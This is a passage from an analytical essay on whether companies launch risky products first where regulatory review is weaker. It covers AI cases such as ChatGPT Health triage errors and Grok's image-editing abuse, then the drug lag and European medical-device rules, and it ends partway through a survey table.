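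Independent testers found serious faults in ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues, a team led from the Mount Sinai medical school in New York, published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Doctors wrote 60 patient cases, and the team varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers. In 52% of the cases that doctors classed as emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended something less urgent than going to hospital at once. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but did worse when the danger was less obvious. The test used written cases rather than conversations with patients, so the error rate in real use could be higher or lower.

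The team published its results about seven weeks after the launch, so early users outside Europe had the product before any independent result of this kind was available. European law might not have changed that. If Health isn't a medical device, no European body would have had to test its medical advice, and a data-protection authority would have asked about records and consent rather than missed emergencies.

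OpenAI's motive for staggering the release of Health is unknown. At launch, it said it planned to make Health available to "all users on web and iOS in the coming weeks", which, read literally, includes Europeans. This suggests that OpenAI was preparing to comply with Europe's strict rules rather than avoiding review. But a plan is easy to announce, and there is no public evidence of what OpenAI was doing about European compliance in January.

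### Grok's image tools

Unlike in the other cases, Musk's company xAI did not initially hold back its product, the chatbot Grok, from countries with strict rules. In late December 2025, people on Musk's social network X began asking Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of women, and in some cases children, and it posted the results publicly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes thousands of sexualised images within 24 hours.

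X first restricted the feature to paying users, but TechSpot found that free users could still edit images through X's website and by pressing on a picture in its phone app, and that the separate Grok app had not changed. On 14 January 2026, X announced two stronger measures, which news reports often merged. X said it had blocked all users worldwide from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. It geoblocked only the generation of new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, in places where such images are illegal. The statement, which DW quotes at length, covered the Grok account and Grok within X.

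So after 14 January, X's stated policy still allowed users in countries without such a law to generate pictures of real people in underwear. In practice, the difference between countries may have been smaller at first, because the announced blocks did not work everywhere. The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that users could still undress people in photographs the next day.

Geoblocking is poorly suited to preventing this harm. X based the block on the user's location, but the person harmed is the one in the picture. A man in a country with no relevant law could make an image of a woman in Manchester, and her country's ban would not stop him.

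Regulators acted after the harm had occurred. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reports that California opened an investigation on the day of X's announcement. Two days later, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had already begun an inquiry, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within a few weeks, after X promised safeguards.

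This was not review avoidance, because the countries that later objected had not required approval before launch and got the tool as early as everyone else. xAI did use differences between laws afterwards, by giving part of the protection only to people in countries where the images were illegal. Releasing one product everywhere and then fixing it country by country, as the law requires, is closer to regulatory arbitrage in general. It may also be a more common way than review avoidance for people in lenient countries to end up with the riskier version.

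### Chinese developers that launch abroad first

China's rules give developers there a reason to launch elsewhere. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public in mainland China must register it with the authorities and pass a security assessment if it could influence public opinion, a condition officials interpret broadly. Services not offered to the public in mainland China are exempt. A developer in Shanghai can therefore release an app in the United States or Brazil without the registration and approval it would need to release the same app at home.

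The assessment is a real pre-market review, but only some of it concerns safety in the usual sense. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks to check, starting with threats to the political order, followed by discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of people's rights. Developers must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. A company that launches abroad to avoid this process may be avoiding censorship more than a safety check. Foreign users might welcome that, but they still lose whatever protection the other checks provide.

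MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, is the most suggestive example. Its first app for chatting with invented characters, Glow, launched in China in 2022 and disappeared from Chinese app stores in 2023. The company launched a similar app, Talkie, abroad that June. A Chinese counterpart, Xingye, followed in September, shortly after MiniMax received approval for its model. MiniMax may have used foreign markets while it could not operate at home, or it may have been going through the Chinese approval process all along and sold elsewhere in the meantime, as Waymo did in Arizona. The second explanation is somewhat more likely because MiniMax obtained approval within weeks of the new rules taking effect.

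Other launches don't support a general pattern. Kuaishou opened its video generator, Kling, to Chinese users in June 2024 and to the rest of the world the following month. Manus, an agent built by a company with Chinese founders, attracted attention abroad in March 2025 before it had a Chinese version. It relied partly on Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China, so the company would have needed a different model there regardless of the registration rule. Foreign customers also tend to pay more for software. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so people in every country can get them at the same time.

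The difference in review is therefore clear, and some early versions did go abroad first. But the evidence doesn't include a document or statement in which a developer gives the registration rule as its reason. Chinese companies have even less incentive than American ones to put such a reason in writing, since it would amount to telling their government that they had bypassed it.

### Were Nigeria and Kenya used as test sites?

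*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) presents the broadest version of this worry, arguing that technology companies repeat a colonial habit of trying out new methods on people with little power to object. Software firms routinely release unfinished "beta" versions to find faults in real use. The paper calls testing them on users with weak legal protection a form of "ethics dumping", a term for moving harmful research practices to countries where the rules allow them.

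Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that used data from Facebook profiles to target voters. They write that it tested and developed its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them in Britain and the United States, and that it chose the two countries partly for their weaker data-protection laws. Britain had had a general data-protection law for decades when Kenya passed its first in 2019. Nigeria issued its first detailed regulation the same year.

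Kenya's August 2017 election campaign could not have been a trial run for Cambridge Analytica's work for Donald Trump, because the American presidential election had taken place nine months earlier. One of the firm's executives, secretly filmed by Britain's Channel 4, boasted of work in Kenya's 2013 election. That timing would fit the claim about testing better, but the work he described was mainly party branding, speeches and large surveys.

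Nigeria's 2015 election came before the American election of 2016. According to press investigations, a wealthy supporter of President Goodluck Jonathan hired Cambridge Analytica, and its work there included a violent video meant to frighten voters away from his opponent and an offer of hacked private emails. Neither was an early version of a data-driven tool. Britain's data-protection regulator, which seized the company's servers, concluded in 2020 that it had mostly used common techniques and widely available software, and doubted some of its claims about them. If the tools were ordinary, the company had less to test in Nigeria before using them in the United States.

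Local politicians in both countries paid for the campaigns, so Cambridge Analytica also had a commercial reason to work there, regardless of privacy law. The payments don't excuse what the firm did to Nigerians and Kenyans, and a company can earn money from a politician while practising its methods on voters. But weak law alone can't establish why the firm went there.

Another reply is that AI products never tested in Nigeria or Kenya will work badly for people there, as speech software trained only on American accents does. Mohamed and his co-authors would probably agree, since they object to tests in which the people tested have no say and get no benefit. Their argument is strongest as a warning about who bears the risks of a trial. It offers only one contested example of a company putting a riskier AI product in Africa first to avoid review.

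### What five cases can support

| Case | Was review weaker there? | Did a riskier or earlier version go there? | Is there evidence that escaping review was a reason? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Arizona | Yes, no permit needed | Yes, the prototypes California had barred | Yes, Uber refused to apply and then moved | Review avoidance |
| ChatGPT Health | Yes, mainly in privacy law | Partly, since Europeans already had ordinary ChatGPT | No | Staggered release, motive unknown |
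| Grok's image tools | No approval needed in the countries that objected | Not at launch, but later fixes varied by country | No | Not review avoidance |
| Chinese apps abroad | Yes, though much of the Chinese review is political | Sometimes | Only the order of events | Unproven |
| Campaign tools in Nigeria and Kenya | Yes, in data-protection law | Doubtful | Asserted, without a company document | Unproven |

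One confirmed case shows that review avoidance happens, but not how often. One out of five doesn't imply a rate of 20%, because these cases were included for looking suspicious rather than drawn at random from all AI releases. GovAI's count of late releases was systematic, but it did not single out review avoidance. The Uber case also involves physical machines on public roads, for which some states require permits, whereas chatbot makers usually face no such review.

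Many cases like Uber's could stay hidden. Uber's became known because Californian officials made the refusal public, and because somebody then died and a federal agency with the power to demand records explained why. To take an invented figure, suppose one such move in twenty led to an accident serious enough for that kind of investigation. Twenty moves would then produce one known case on average, and the public would learn little about the other nineteen. But a single known case is also compatible with there having been only one move, so we can't tell from the known cases how many there were.

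Cases are most likely to stay hidden where review is weakest, because a state that doesn't require companies to report anything has no records to check. Tesla ran robotaxis in Texas for almost a year before an official count became public. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reports that the number, 42, came out on the day the new state rules took effect. Reuters could expose Tesla's inactivity in California only because California keeps records of test miles. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice in a country with no duty to report accidents, there may be neither a permit file nor an incident report, and the person harmed may never connect the harm with the advice.

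Some cases can be missed because they leave no trace, such as when a company quietly drops a country from its plans after reading the rules or runs a trial under another brand name. Cases can also be overcounted, because stories about powerful companies experimenting on poor countries spread easily. The Kenyan example has circulated for years even though its dates don't fit the claim.

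## Do drug makers launch first where review is lighter?

Launch dates are better documented for medicines than for AI products, because approval and sales data show when each drug reached each country. From the 1960s to the 1980s, companies often launched new drugs in Britain before the United States, where review was stricter and slower. American review sped up in the 1990s, and the United States became the most common place for first launches. Companies clearly consider review when they decide where to launch first, but it's less clear that they were avoiding scrutiny rather than a long wait.

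### The American law of 1962

Since 1938, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the safety of new drugs before they are sold. Under the original law, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days.

Congress tightened the law after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took. According to Henninger's *Drug Lag*, it caused several thousand babies in Europe to be born with deformities. The United States largely escaped, though the FDA had not rejected the drug. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank critical of the agency, points out that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the harm came to light, and argues that it might well have approved it. If so, Americans were spared because Europeans took the drug first. This is a harsh example of a learning effect, but it did not depend on companies avoiding review, since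 thalidomide's German maker had launched it at home.

The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies also had to submit animal results and a plan before testing a drug on people, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA didn't respond within 60 days. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) puts the average approval time at seven months before the amendments and 27 months from 1967 on.

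Britain responded to thalidomide more mildly. It had no safety review before sale until it set up a committee in 1963, and it did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. So for most of a decade, two rich countries with similar standards of medicine had very different rules.

### The drug lag

Researchers called the resulting delay in the United States the "drug lag". *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared launches from 1962 to 1971. The number of new drugs available only in Britain was nearly four times the number available only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first as came to the United States first. The lag was greatest for heart, stomach, lung, diuretic and antibacterial drugs.

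The lag lasted well beyond that decade. Kaitin, Mattison and colleagues (1989), in *The drug lag*, found that Britain was first with 114 drugs between 1977 and 1987, and the United States with 41. Britain led by an average of about five years when it was first, and the United States by less than two and a half. The overall lag was 1.9 years in both 1978–1982 and 1983–1987.

By then Britain had required proof of efficacy for years, so differences in what companies had to prove explain the later lag less well than the earlier one. The FDA was still slow, with reviews averaging about 31 months in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009).

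These counts and GovAI's count of AI releases share a weakness, because companies may simply launch at home first. A British company that starts in Britain isn't necessarily avoiding the FDA. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977) reduced this problem by looking only at drugs from American laboratories that went on sale in Britain.

| Year of British launch | American-discovered drugs launched in Britain | In the US earlier | In the US the same year | In the US later or not yet | Share that reached Britain first |
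|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 57 | 38 | 13 | 6 | 11% |
| 1963–65 | 33 | 16 | 5 | 12 | 36% |
| 1966–68 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 42% |
| 1969–71 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 38% |
| 1972–74 | 28 | 8 | 2 | 18 | 64% |

The number of these drugs that reached Britain first tripled, even though the total halved. The American market was much larger than the British one, so a company interested only in sales would normally have started at home. Launching in Britain first also cost money. American law prohibited companies from exporting drugs that the FDA had not approved, so they had to make those drugs in foreign factories.

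Grabowski and Vernon attribute the shift mainly to the difference in regulation. The timing only partly supports this, since the share rose soon after 1962, stayed fairly flat, and rose again just after Britain tightened its own law in 1971. The second rise may have been a late response to the American law, if companies needed years to build foreign factories and change their habits. Or companies may have cared more about the FDA's slowness than about Britain's leniency.

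This is much better evidence than a few suspicious cases, because it covers many products and the obvious commercial reasons favor launching in the United States first. It still doesn't show whether companies were avoiding American review or waiting to get through it. Of the 18 drugs in the last row, six reached the United States later and 12 had not arrived by the time of the count. Companies may have sold the six only in Britain while the FDA reviewed them. The other 12 might have been unable to pass American review, but some may just have been waiting for it.

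### How much did the law cost drug companies?

Fewer new drugs reached Americans after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues count 233 new drugs in the United States between 1957 and 1961, but only 76 between 1967 and 1971. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the 1962 law to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without it. His prediction relied on measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He attributed the entire gap between his prediction and the actual number to the law.

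The FDA suggested that the missing drugs were mostly of little value. Peltzman checked this against the judgments of hospitals, state health programmes and the American Medical Association, and found that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. This makes it hard to dismiss the decline as the removal of ineffective drugs, though it doesn't show that the efficacy rule was useless.

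However, thalidomide could have made doctors and companies more cautious without any new law. Safety tests were becoming more elaborate, and scientists may already have found the drugs that were easier to discover. Peltzman's method attributes all of these effects to regulation.

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to separate the effect of regulation from other causes. They measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and launched at home per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this figure fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They assumed that causes other than regulation explained the whole British decline and had reduced American productivity by the same factor. They attributed the rest of the American decline to the 1962 law, which by this estimate had roughly doubled the cost of each new drug.

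That estimate is probably low, since Britain had also tightened its rules in 1963 and British companies had to meet American requirements to sell there. But the comparison is only valid if the two industries were otherwise alike. It also measures the cost of innovation rather than the order of launches. It shows why a company might want to sell abroad first, and the evidence that many did is in the table of American-discovered drugs.

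### The turn after 1992

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to act on 90% of the most urgent applications within six months and 90% of the others within a year. Average review time fell from about 24 months in 1992 to 14 in 2002.

Grabowski and Wang (2006), in *The Quantity And Quality Of Worldwide New Drug Introductions, 1982–2003*, traced where companies first launched 919 new drugs:

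| Place of first launch | 1982–1992 | 1993–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 156 |
| European Union | 260 | 151 |
| Japan | 143 | 95 |
| Rest of the world | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 482 | 437 |

The American share rose from 9% to 36%, while the European share fell from 54% to 35%. For drugs that were the first of their kind, the American share reached 68%. Foreign companies also came to favour the United States, so the change was not just due to American companies launching at home.

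Olson (2009) tested whether faster review led drug makers to launch first in the United States, using drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2001. She estimated that shorter reviews made a first launch there 14% more likely. Other changes connected with the reform, such as quicker development and perhaps a better chance of approval, added about 30%. Her results suggest that a country can attract first launches by reviewing drugs faster.

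Faster review isn't necessarily weaker, though. The FDA had more staff after 1992, and companies tested their drugs on more patients. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, found no link between shorter reviews and more serious reactions after accounting for other differences between drugs. The reforms did relax some requirements. From 1997, the FDA could accept one good clinical study in some cases where it had usually wanted two. But it still required proof that drugs worked, so the United States would be an unlikely choice for companies trying to avoid scrutiny.

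### Olson's two effects

A selection effect would make drugs launched first abroad more harmful when they later reach the United States, while a learning effect would make them safer. Olson (2013) tried to measure the two effects separately in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*. She took drugs the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004 and counted U.S. reports of adverse reactions to each drug in its first two years there.

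Drugs that had been used abroad for longer before American approval had fewer adverse reactions, because regulators learned from the earlier use. Clinical trials are often too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has only about a one-in-four chance of including even one case. If 300,000 people abroad take the drug, about 30 will be injured, and regulators elsewhere have a chance to notice.

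After adjusting for the length of foreign use, Olson also found fewer serious reactions to drugs launched first in the United States than to drugs launched first abroad. That could be a selection effect. A comparison that ignores the length of foreign use could miss both this difference and the benefit of foreign experience. To take invented figures, suppose drugs launched first in the United States cause 60 reactions each, while drugs launched first abroad would cause 100, but experience there lets American doctors prevent 40. A simple comparison would find 60 in each group.

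This may explain an apparent conflict with the earlier results of Grabowski and Wang (2008), who studied 293 drugs. They estimated that a drug with 12 months of foreign use caused about 20 fewer serious reactions a year than one launched first in the United States. The average was 60, so this is a large learning effect. But they found no significant difference when they replaced the length of foreign use with a yes-or-no measure of whether the drug had launched abroad first. Olson points out that they did not test the two measures together.

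Her coefficients for first launch in the United States are −0.54 for less novel drugs and −0.53 for novel ones. They can't plausibly mean half a reaction fewer per drug, which would be a trivial difference when many drugs have dozens of reports. Models of counts usually work on a logarithmic scale, as Grabowski and Wang's does:

expected reactions = e^(*a* + *bx* + other factors)

Here *x* is 1 for a drug launched first in the United States and 0 for any other drug, and *b* is the coefficient. Launching first in the United States therefore multiplies the expected number of reactions by e^*b*. Assuming that Olson's model has this usual form, the results translate as follows:

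| Type of drug | Coefficient | Multiplier | Difference in serious reactions | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less novel | −0.54 | 0.58 | 42% fewer | 10% to 62% fewer |
| Novel | −0.53 | 0.59 | 41% fewer | 4% to 64% fewer |

The ranges, calculated from Olson's standard errors, are wide. The difference is probably real but could be small. The percentages also apply to a comparison with drugs that had launched abroad only shortly before their US launch. A drug used abroad for years could have as few reactions as one launched first in the United States, or fewer.

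### Were companies sending riskier drugs abroad?

Olson's result is what we would expect if companies took their safest drugs to the FDA first and tried the more doubtful ones elsewhere. She suggests something similar, that a first launch in the United States may be a sign of a good application in ways her other data do not capture.

Olson found almost the same difference among novel drugs as among less novel ones, and novel drugs were more likely to launch first in the United States. Both findings count against one innocent explanation, that companies launched imitations of existing drugs there first and these were safer because doctors already understood drugs of that kind.

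Another explanation is harder to rule out. A company may apply to several regulators at once, and the FDA may take longer over a doubtful drug. The drug then goes on sale abroad first because the FDA was cautious, not because the company planned it. Olson's analysis accounts for review time, but that is only a rough measure of how doubtful an application looked.

Review abroad was also not clearly weaker in these years. Of the 228 drugs in her sample that launched first abroad, 149 started in the EU, which had demanding standards and introduced a central approval procedure in 1995. (Europe's rules for medical devices stayed lighter for longer.) The results are therefore consistent with companies avoiding stricter review, but they don't prove it. The two groups of drugs differed in risk, but it is doubtful that review abroad was weaker, and there is no direct evidence of motive.

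The study could also miss the worst cases because it includes only drugs that the FDA approved. A dangerous drug that a company sold abroad and never brought to the United States would not appear. Olson cites Abraham and Davis (2005), who found that American regulation had delayed or kept out risky drugs compared with British regulation. This suggests that people in Britain, the more lenient country, sometimes got riskier drugs, whatever the companies intended.

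Olson's data come from voluntary reports, which miss many reactions and can attribute a reaction to the wrong drug. She counted only reactions in the United States, so her figures can't show how many people abroad were hurt while others learned from their experience. When American review sped up, Americans got new drugs sooner, but they were also more often the people whose injuries revealed the risks.

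### Price as a rival explanation

Companies also prefer to launch where they can charge more. Most rich countries negotiate or limit drug prices, while the United States has largely let companies set them. A low price in one country can reduce prices elsewhere. Traders may buy a drug cheaply in Portugal and resell it in Germany, or the German authorities may cite the Portuguese price when they negotiate their own. A company may therefore earn more by delaying its launch in Portugal, even if the Portuguese price would cover its costs.

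*The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2003) followed 85 drugs that had launched in the United States or Britain between 1994 and 1998. Across 25 countries, the drugs had 1,167 launches, about 55% of the possible total. In the United States, 73 of the drugs launched, compared with 66 in Germany and 64 in Britain, but only 26 in Portugal and 13 in Japan.

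The researchers estimated each drug's likely price in a country from the prices of similar drugs already on sale there. Drugs launched sooner where expected prices were higher and expected sales were larger. A one-unit rise in the price measure made an unlaunched drug about 26% more likely to launch at any given time. Countries from which traders were likely to export cheap drugs to the rest of the EU had some of the longest waits.

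The researchers then looked at 29 drugs that had received a single approval for the whole EU. Each drug had passed safety review in 14 countries on the same day, so differences in review could not explain why some of those countries got it later. Expected price still mattered, and its effect was larger than in the full sample. This is strong evidence that companies stagger launches for reasons unrelated to safety. AstraZeneca funded the study and employed one of its authors, and drug companies have an interest in showing that low prices delay access.

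*Patents, Price Controls and Access to New Drugs* (Lanjouw, 2005) covers 68 rich and poor countries from 1982 to 2002. Price controls tended to discourage quick launches in these countries too. Any one country got fewer than half of the new drugs sold worldwide, and those it did get often arrived six or seven years after they had reached another country.

Regulation explains the early American drug lag better than price does. In the 1960s and 1970s, the size of the American market and the freedom to set prices should have brought drugs there first, but many launched first in Britain. After 1992, quicker review and higher prices both favoured the United States. Europe sped up its approvals in the same decade and still lost first launches, which suggests that price mattered a good deal. Olson's estimates indicate that review speed mattered too, but no study here measures how much of the whole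 shift each factor caused.

The price studies also don't show whether companies sold weaker drugs in lenient countries. Danzon and colleagues excluded "local" drugs, those launched in neither the United States nor Britain, because many probably could not meet strict efficacy standards. Such a drug could be ineffective but harmless, or it could be dangerous.

### Where new drugs launch first today

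The United States still has the most first launches, but China has overtaken Europe. In *The Changing Landscape of Global Biopharmaceutical Leadership, 2004–2024*, Feyman, O'Brien and Campbell (2026) found that 37.8% of first launches in 2024 were in the United States, 28.7% in China, up from 3.3% in 2004, and 8.5% in Europe. These figures include new versions of existing medicines, so they aren't directly comparable with those for 1982–2003, but the researchers found similar trends among new substances alone. They work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, an American research group funded by drug companies.

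Europe's small share doesn't mean that its regulator has become the strictest. *Comparison Of Approval Dates Of New Substances* (Batscheider, Shlaen and colleagues, 2025) examined drugs approved from 2018 to November 2023. Of the 237 that both the FDA and its European counterpart approved, the FDA was more than six months ahead for 57% and more than six months behind for 11%. Approval dates alone can't show how much of that gap came from slower European review and how much from companies applying to the FDA first.

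Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025, and 30 of them were available only in China, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Feyman and colleagues suggest that faster Chinese reviews contributed to the growth there, along with research funding and a hospital system that makes it easier to recruit patients for trials.

Foreign companies went to Britain in the 1960s to escape the FDA, whereas most of the drugs that launched first in China in the 2024 figures were probably developed by Chinese companies. Those companies developed 26.2% of all the drugs in the figures, close to the 28.7% that launched first in China. GlobalData's *Very Few Chinese-Developed Drugs Reach Global Patients* (2026) counts only 19 drugs developed by Chinese companies in the past ten years that any other country has approved. Some of the rest might fail a review abroad,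 but their makers may never have submitted many of them elsewhere.

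## What happened when Europe's lighter rules for medical devices were tightened?

The order of drug launches changed after American review sped up, but with medical devices, Europe tightened its own more lenient rules. For years, companies launched their riskiest new implants in Europe well before the United States. The EU began applying a stricter law in May 2021, and by 2022 most companies in one survey planned to put American approval first. This suggests that rules affect the order of launches, but approval under the new European law was also slower, more expensive and harder to predict than under the old one.

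### The old difference between Europe and America

Under the EU's 1993 directive, the maker of a high-risk device such as an artificial heart valve chose one of more than 70 notified bodies to review it. If that body was satisfied that the device was safe and performed as intended, the device got a CE mark and could be sold throughout the EU. The FDA also required proof that a high-risk device was effective, which generally meant a randomised trial with thousands of patients that cost tens of millions of dollars.

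*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) traces the difference between American and European device rules to politics. Congress gave the FDA power over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield had injured several thousand women. European governments wrote their directive after a long and frustrating effort to harmonise food and drug rules, and wanted to avoid duplicate approvals. Neither side set its rules in response to patients' demand for new implants, so researchers can more safely attribute later differences between the two markets to the rules.

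American review was not uniformly strict. Most moderate-risk devices, and some high-risk ones, go through a route called 510(k), where the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without a clinical trial. Even under the strict route, premarket approval, regulators often accepted modest evidence. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) describes a review which found that only 27% of 123 studies supporting heart devices approved this way were randomised.

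American approval lagged behind European approval, and the lag depended on the American review route. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives the median lag for devices approved in both places: one month for 510(k) devices and 36.3 months for devices that needed a new premarket approval. A general preference for launching in Europe would not explain such a large difference between the routes.

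The FDA acknowledged in *CDRH's 2018-2020 Strategic Priorities* that Americans had waited "up to four or more years" for life-saving devices because of both its high standard and its own underfunded, inefficient programme. Companies that started in Europe may therefore have been avoiding the FDA's requirements for proof, its delays or both.

Kramer and colleagues cite a consultant's study of seven devices that the FDA rejected between 2002 and 2007, five of which had European approval. The reasons for rejection included missing data and badly designed studies, so the rejections don't show that the five were dangerous.

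### Were the devices launched first in Europe more dangerous?

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched American and European databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. The FDA also approved 206 of the devices. Of these, 129 had reached Europe first and 77 had reached the United States first.

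| Group | Devices | With a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| Approved first in the EU | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| Approved first in the US | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After adjusting for differences such as device type and company size, the researchers estimated that a device approved first in Europe was about 2.9 times as likely, at any given time, to have its first alert or recall as one approved first in America. The 95% confidence interval for this hazard ratio is 1.4 to 6.2, so the size of the difference is quite uncertain. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* gives an estimate of 4.6 for recalls alone.

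The FDA had not approved 103 of the 232 devices. Some makers may have kept a device out of America because they expected it to fail, while others may have seen too little profit there. The study has no matching group of devices sold only in the United States, because every device in it had a CE mark.

Those 103 devices could account for the whole unadjusted difference. If the other 129 had the same 14% rate as the devices approved first in America, about 18 would have had an alert or recall. That would leave 44 cases among the 103 devices approved only in Europe, a rate of about 43%. But the adjusted model treats those 103 separately, so the 2.9 should describe the 129 that reached both markets. The difference therefore probably isn't just due to the devices approved only in Europe.

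Hwang and colleagues suggest that launching a product earlier in its development makes harm more likely. Alternatively, companies may have taken their most novel designs to Europe first. The paper's abstract lists an adjustment for regulatory route, which partly reflects novelty, but none for novelty itself. Either way, Europeans would have received the riskier product or the earlier version, which is the second part of the test for review avoidance.

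### Do recalls measure danger or detection?

A recall happens only when a device has a fault and somebody notices it and acts, so a country may have few recalls because its devices are safe or because nobody is tracking the patients. Recalls also range from a handful of units to millions.

In *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment* (2011), Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall of the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) reached a more favourable view of Europe than Hwang and colleagues did. The BCG team examined 849 of the 1,412 safety reports that European authorities filed from 2005 to 2009, and found 63 comparable to the FDA's most serious class of recall. Scaling up to all 1,412 gave about 105, or 21 a year. The United States also had about 21 a year.

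Davis and colleagues could not calculate the share of European devices that companies recalled, because Europe had no central database of approvals or recalls. Kramer and colleagues note that Europe approved more devices, so an equal number of recalls would mean a lower recall rate there. A lower rate could mean that European devices were safer or that European monitoring missed more problems.

Europe may have monitored devices poorly. The BMJ article *Europeans are left to their own devices* quotes documents from Britain's regulator, which acknowledged that CE-marked devices could enter widespread use "without any organised monitoring of the outcomes". If Europe missed more faults than the United States did, the comparison by Hwang and colleagues probably understates the danger of devices that went to Europe first, especially the 103 that never reached the American market. But more patients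 may have used some devices than others, giving doctors more chances to find faults in the widely used ones.

Stricter review before launch could not have prevented every recall. Davis and colleagues attributed 54% of the serious European recalls to problems that arise after approval, such as manufacturing errors. The other 46% involved problems a reviewer might have caught, such as poor design. The split was almost the same in the United States.

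The FDA responded to BCG's work by citing 12 devices that had been approved in Europe but not in the United States. Grennan and Town report that four had seriously harmed patients and that the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard of effectiveness. The FDA was defending its own system, and 12 selected cases can't show how common such problems were.

### What European doctors learned from American trials

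Grennan and Town avoided the problem with recalls by studying which coronary stents doctors chose to use from 2004 to 2013. These stents are small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. Their monthly data cover the price of each stent and the number used at 372 American hospitals and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain.

| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents on the market | 39 | 11 |
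| Share with a published trial before launch | 20% | 86% |
| Typical number of trial patients, where published | 280 | 1,313 |
| Typical total length of trials, where published | 19 months | 28 months |

Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier on average. Four-fifths of the stent models sold in Europe never reached America, but they made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used. The stents that went into American trials already looked better when they launched in Europe, apparently because companies selected the more promising ones to take to the FDA. European doctors also tended to prefer those stents.

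After launch, European use of stents that were in American trials fluctuated at first, then steadied and rose. Use of the other stents neither steadied nor rose. Heart specialists follow trial results closely at conferences and in journals, so Grennan and Town conclude that European doctors were learning from the American trials.

The researchers found almost no sign that doctors learned from using stents in ordinary practice. Nobody in Europe was systematically recording which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards. Launching a product early somewhere therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from its use. Olson found that regulators did learn from foreign use of drugs, but she was studying harmful reactions, which doctors could report to an existing system.

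In an average month, 49% of the stents that European doctors implanted were not yet available in the United States, or never would be. Hwang told TCTMD that in Europe, devices approved before a clinical trial "essentially aren't used" until results arrive, which is a stronger claim than the stent data support.

Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate how much testing would serve patients and companies best. Longer trials make doctors more certain about a stent's quality, but they delay its launch and deter some companies from launching it at all. The model infers the value of a stent from doctors' choices and produces these estimates:

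- Europe would have gained 3–7% in total benefit by requiring more testing before launch.
- The best trials would have lasted at least 16–17 months longer than Europe required, which is statistically indistinguishable from American policy.
- If America had lowered its testing to Europe's level, Europe would have lost 6.4%, because its doctors would have had less to learn from.

Europe had weaker rules but benefited from the trials that stricter rules required elsewhere. If every country had waited for another to require them, European doctors would have had less evidence.

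These results are more about how well stents work than whether they are safe. Both systems required substantial safety testing, and Grennan and Town saw no sign that unsafe stents had reached the European market. Their model leaves out the effect of stricter rules on early research. In LSE Business Review, Grennan and Town called Europe's new requirements "a step in the right direction" for stents but warned against carelessly applying the result to other products.

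### Companies turned to the United States

The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017, after scandals such as the defective French PIP breast implants, and began applying it in May 2021. The regulation requires more evidence about high-risk devices before and after they go on sale.

The clearest early sign of a reversal came from a 2022 survey by BCG and UCLA Biodesign, a university centre for medical technology. *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU*, by Johnson, McCaney and colleagues, reports that 89% of companies would put American approval first from then on. Among companies with CE-marked products, 23% would also seek approval in Japan and China before the EU. The survey covered 104 senior executives, according to MedTech Dive.

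Executives' opinions of the two systems had changed places since a 2010 survey that Kramer and colleagues summarise:

| Share who found the process predictable | 2010 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 85% | 22% |
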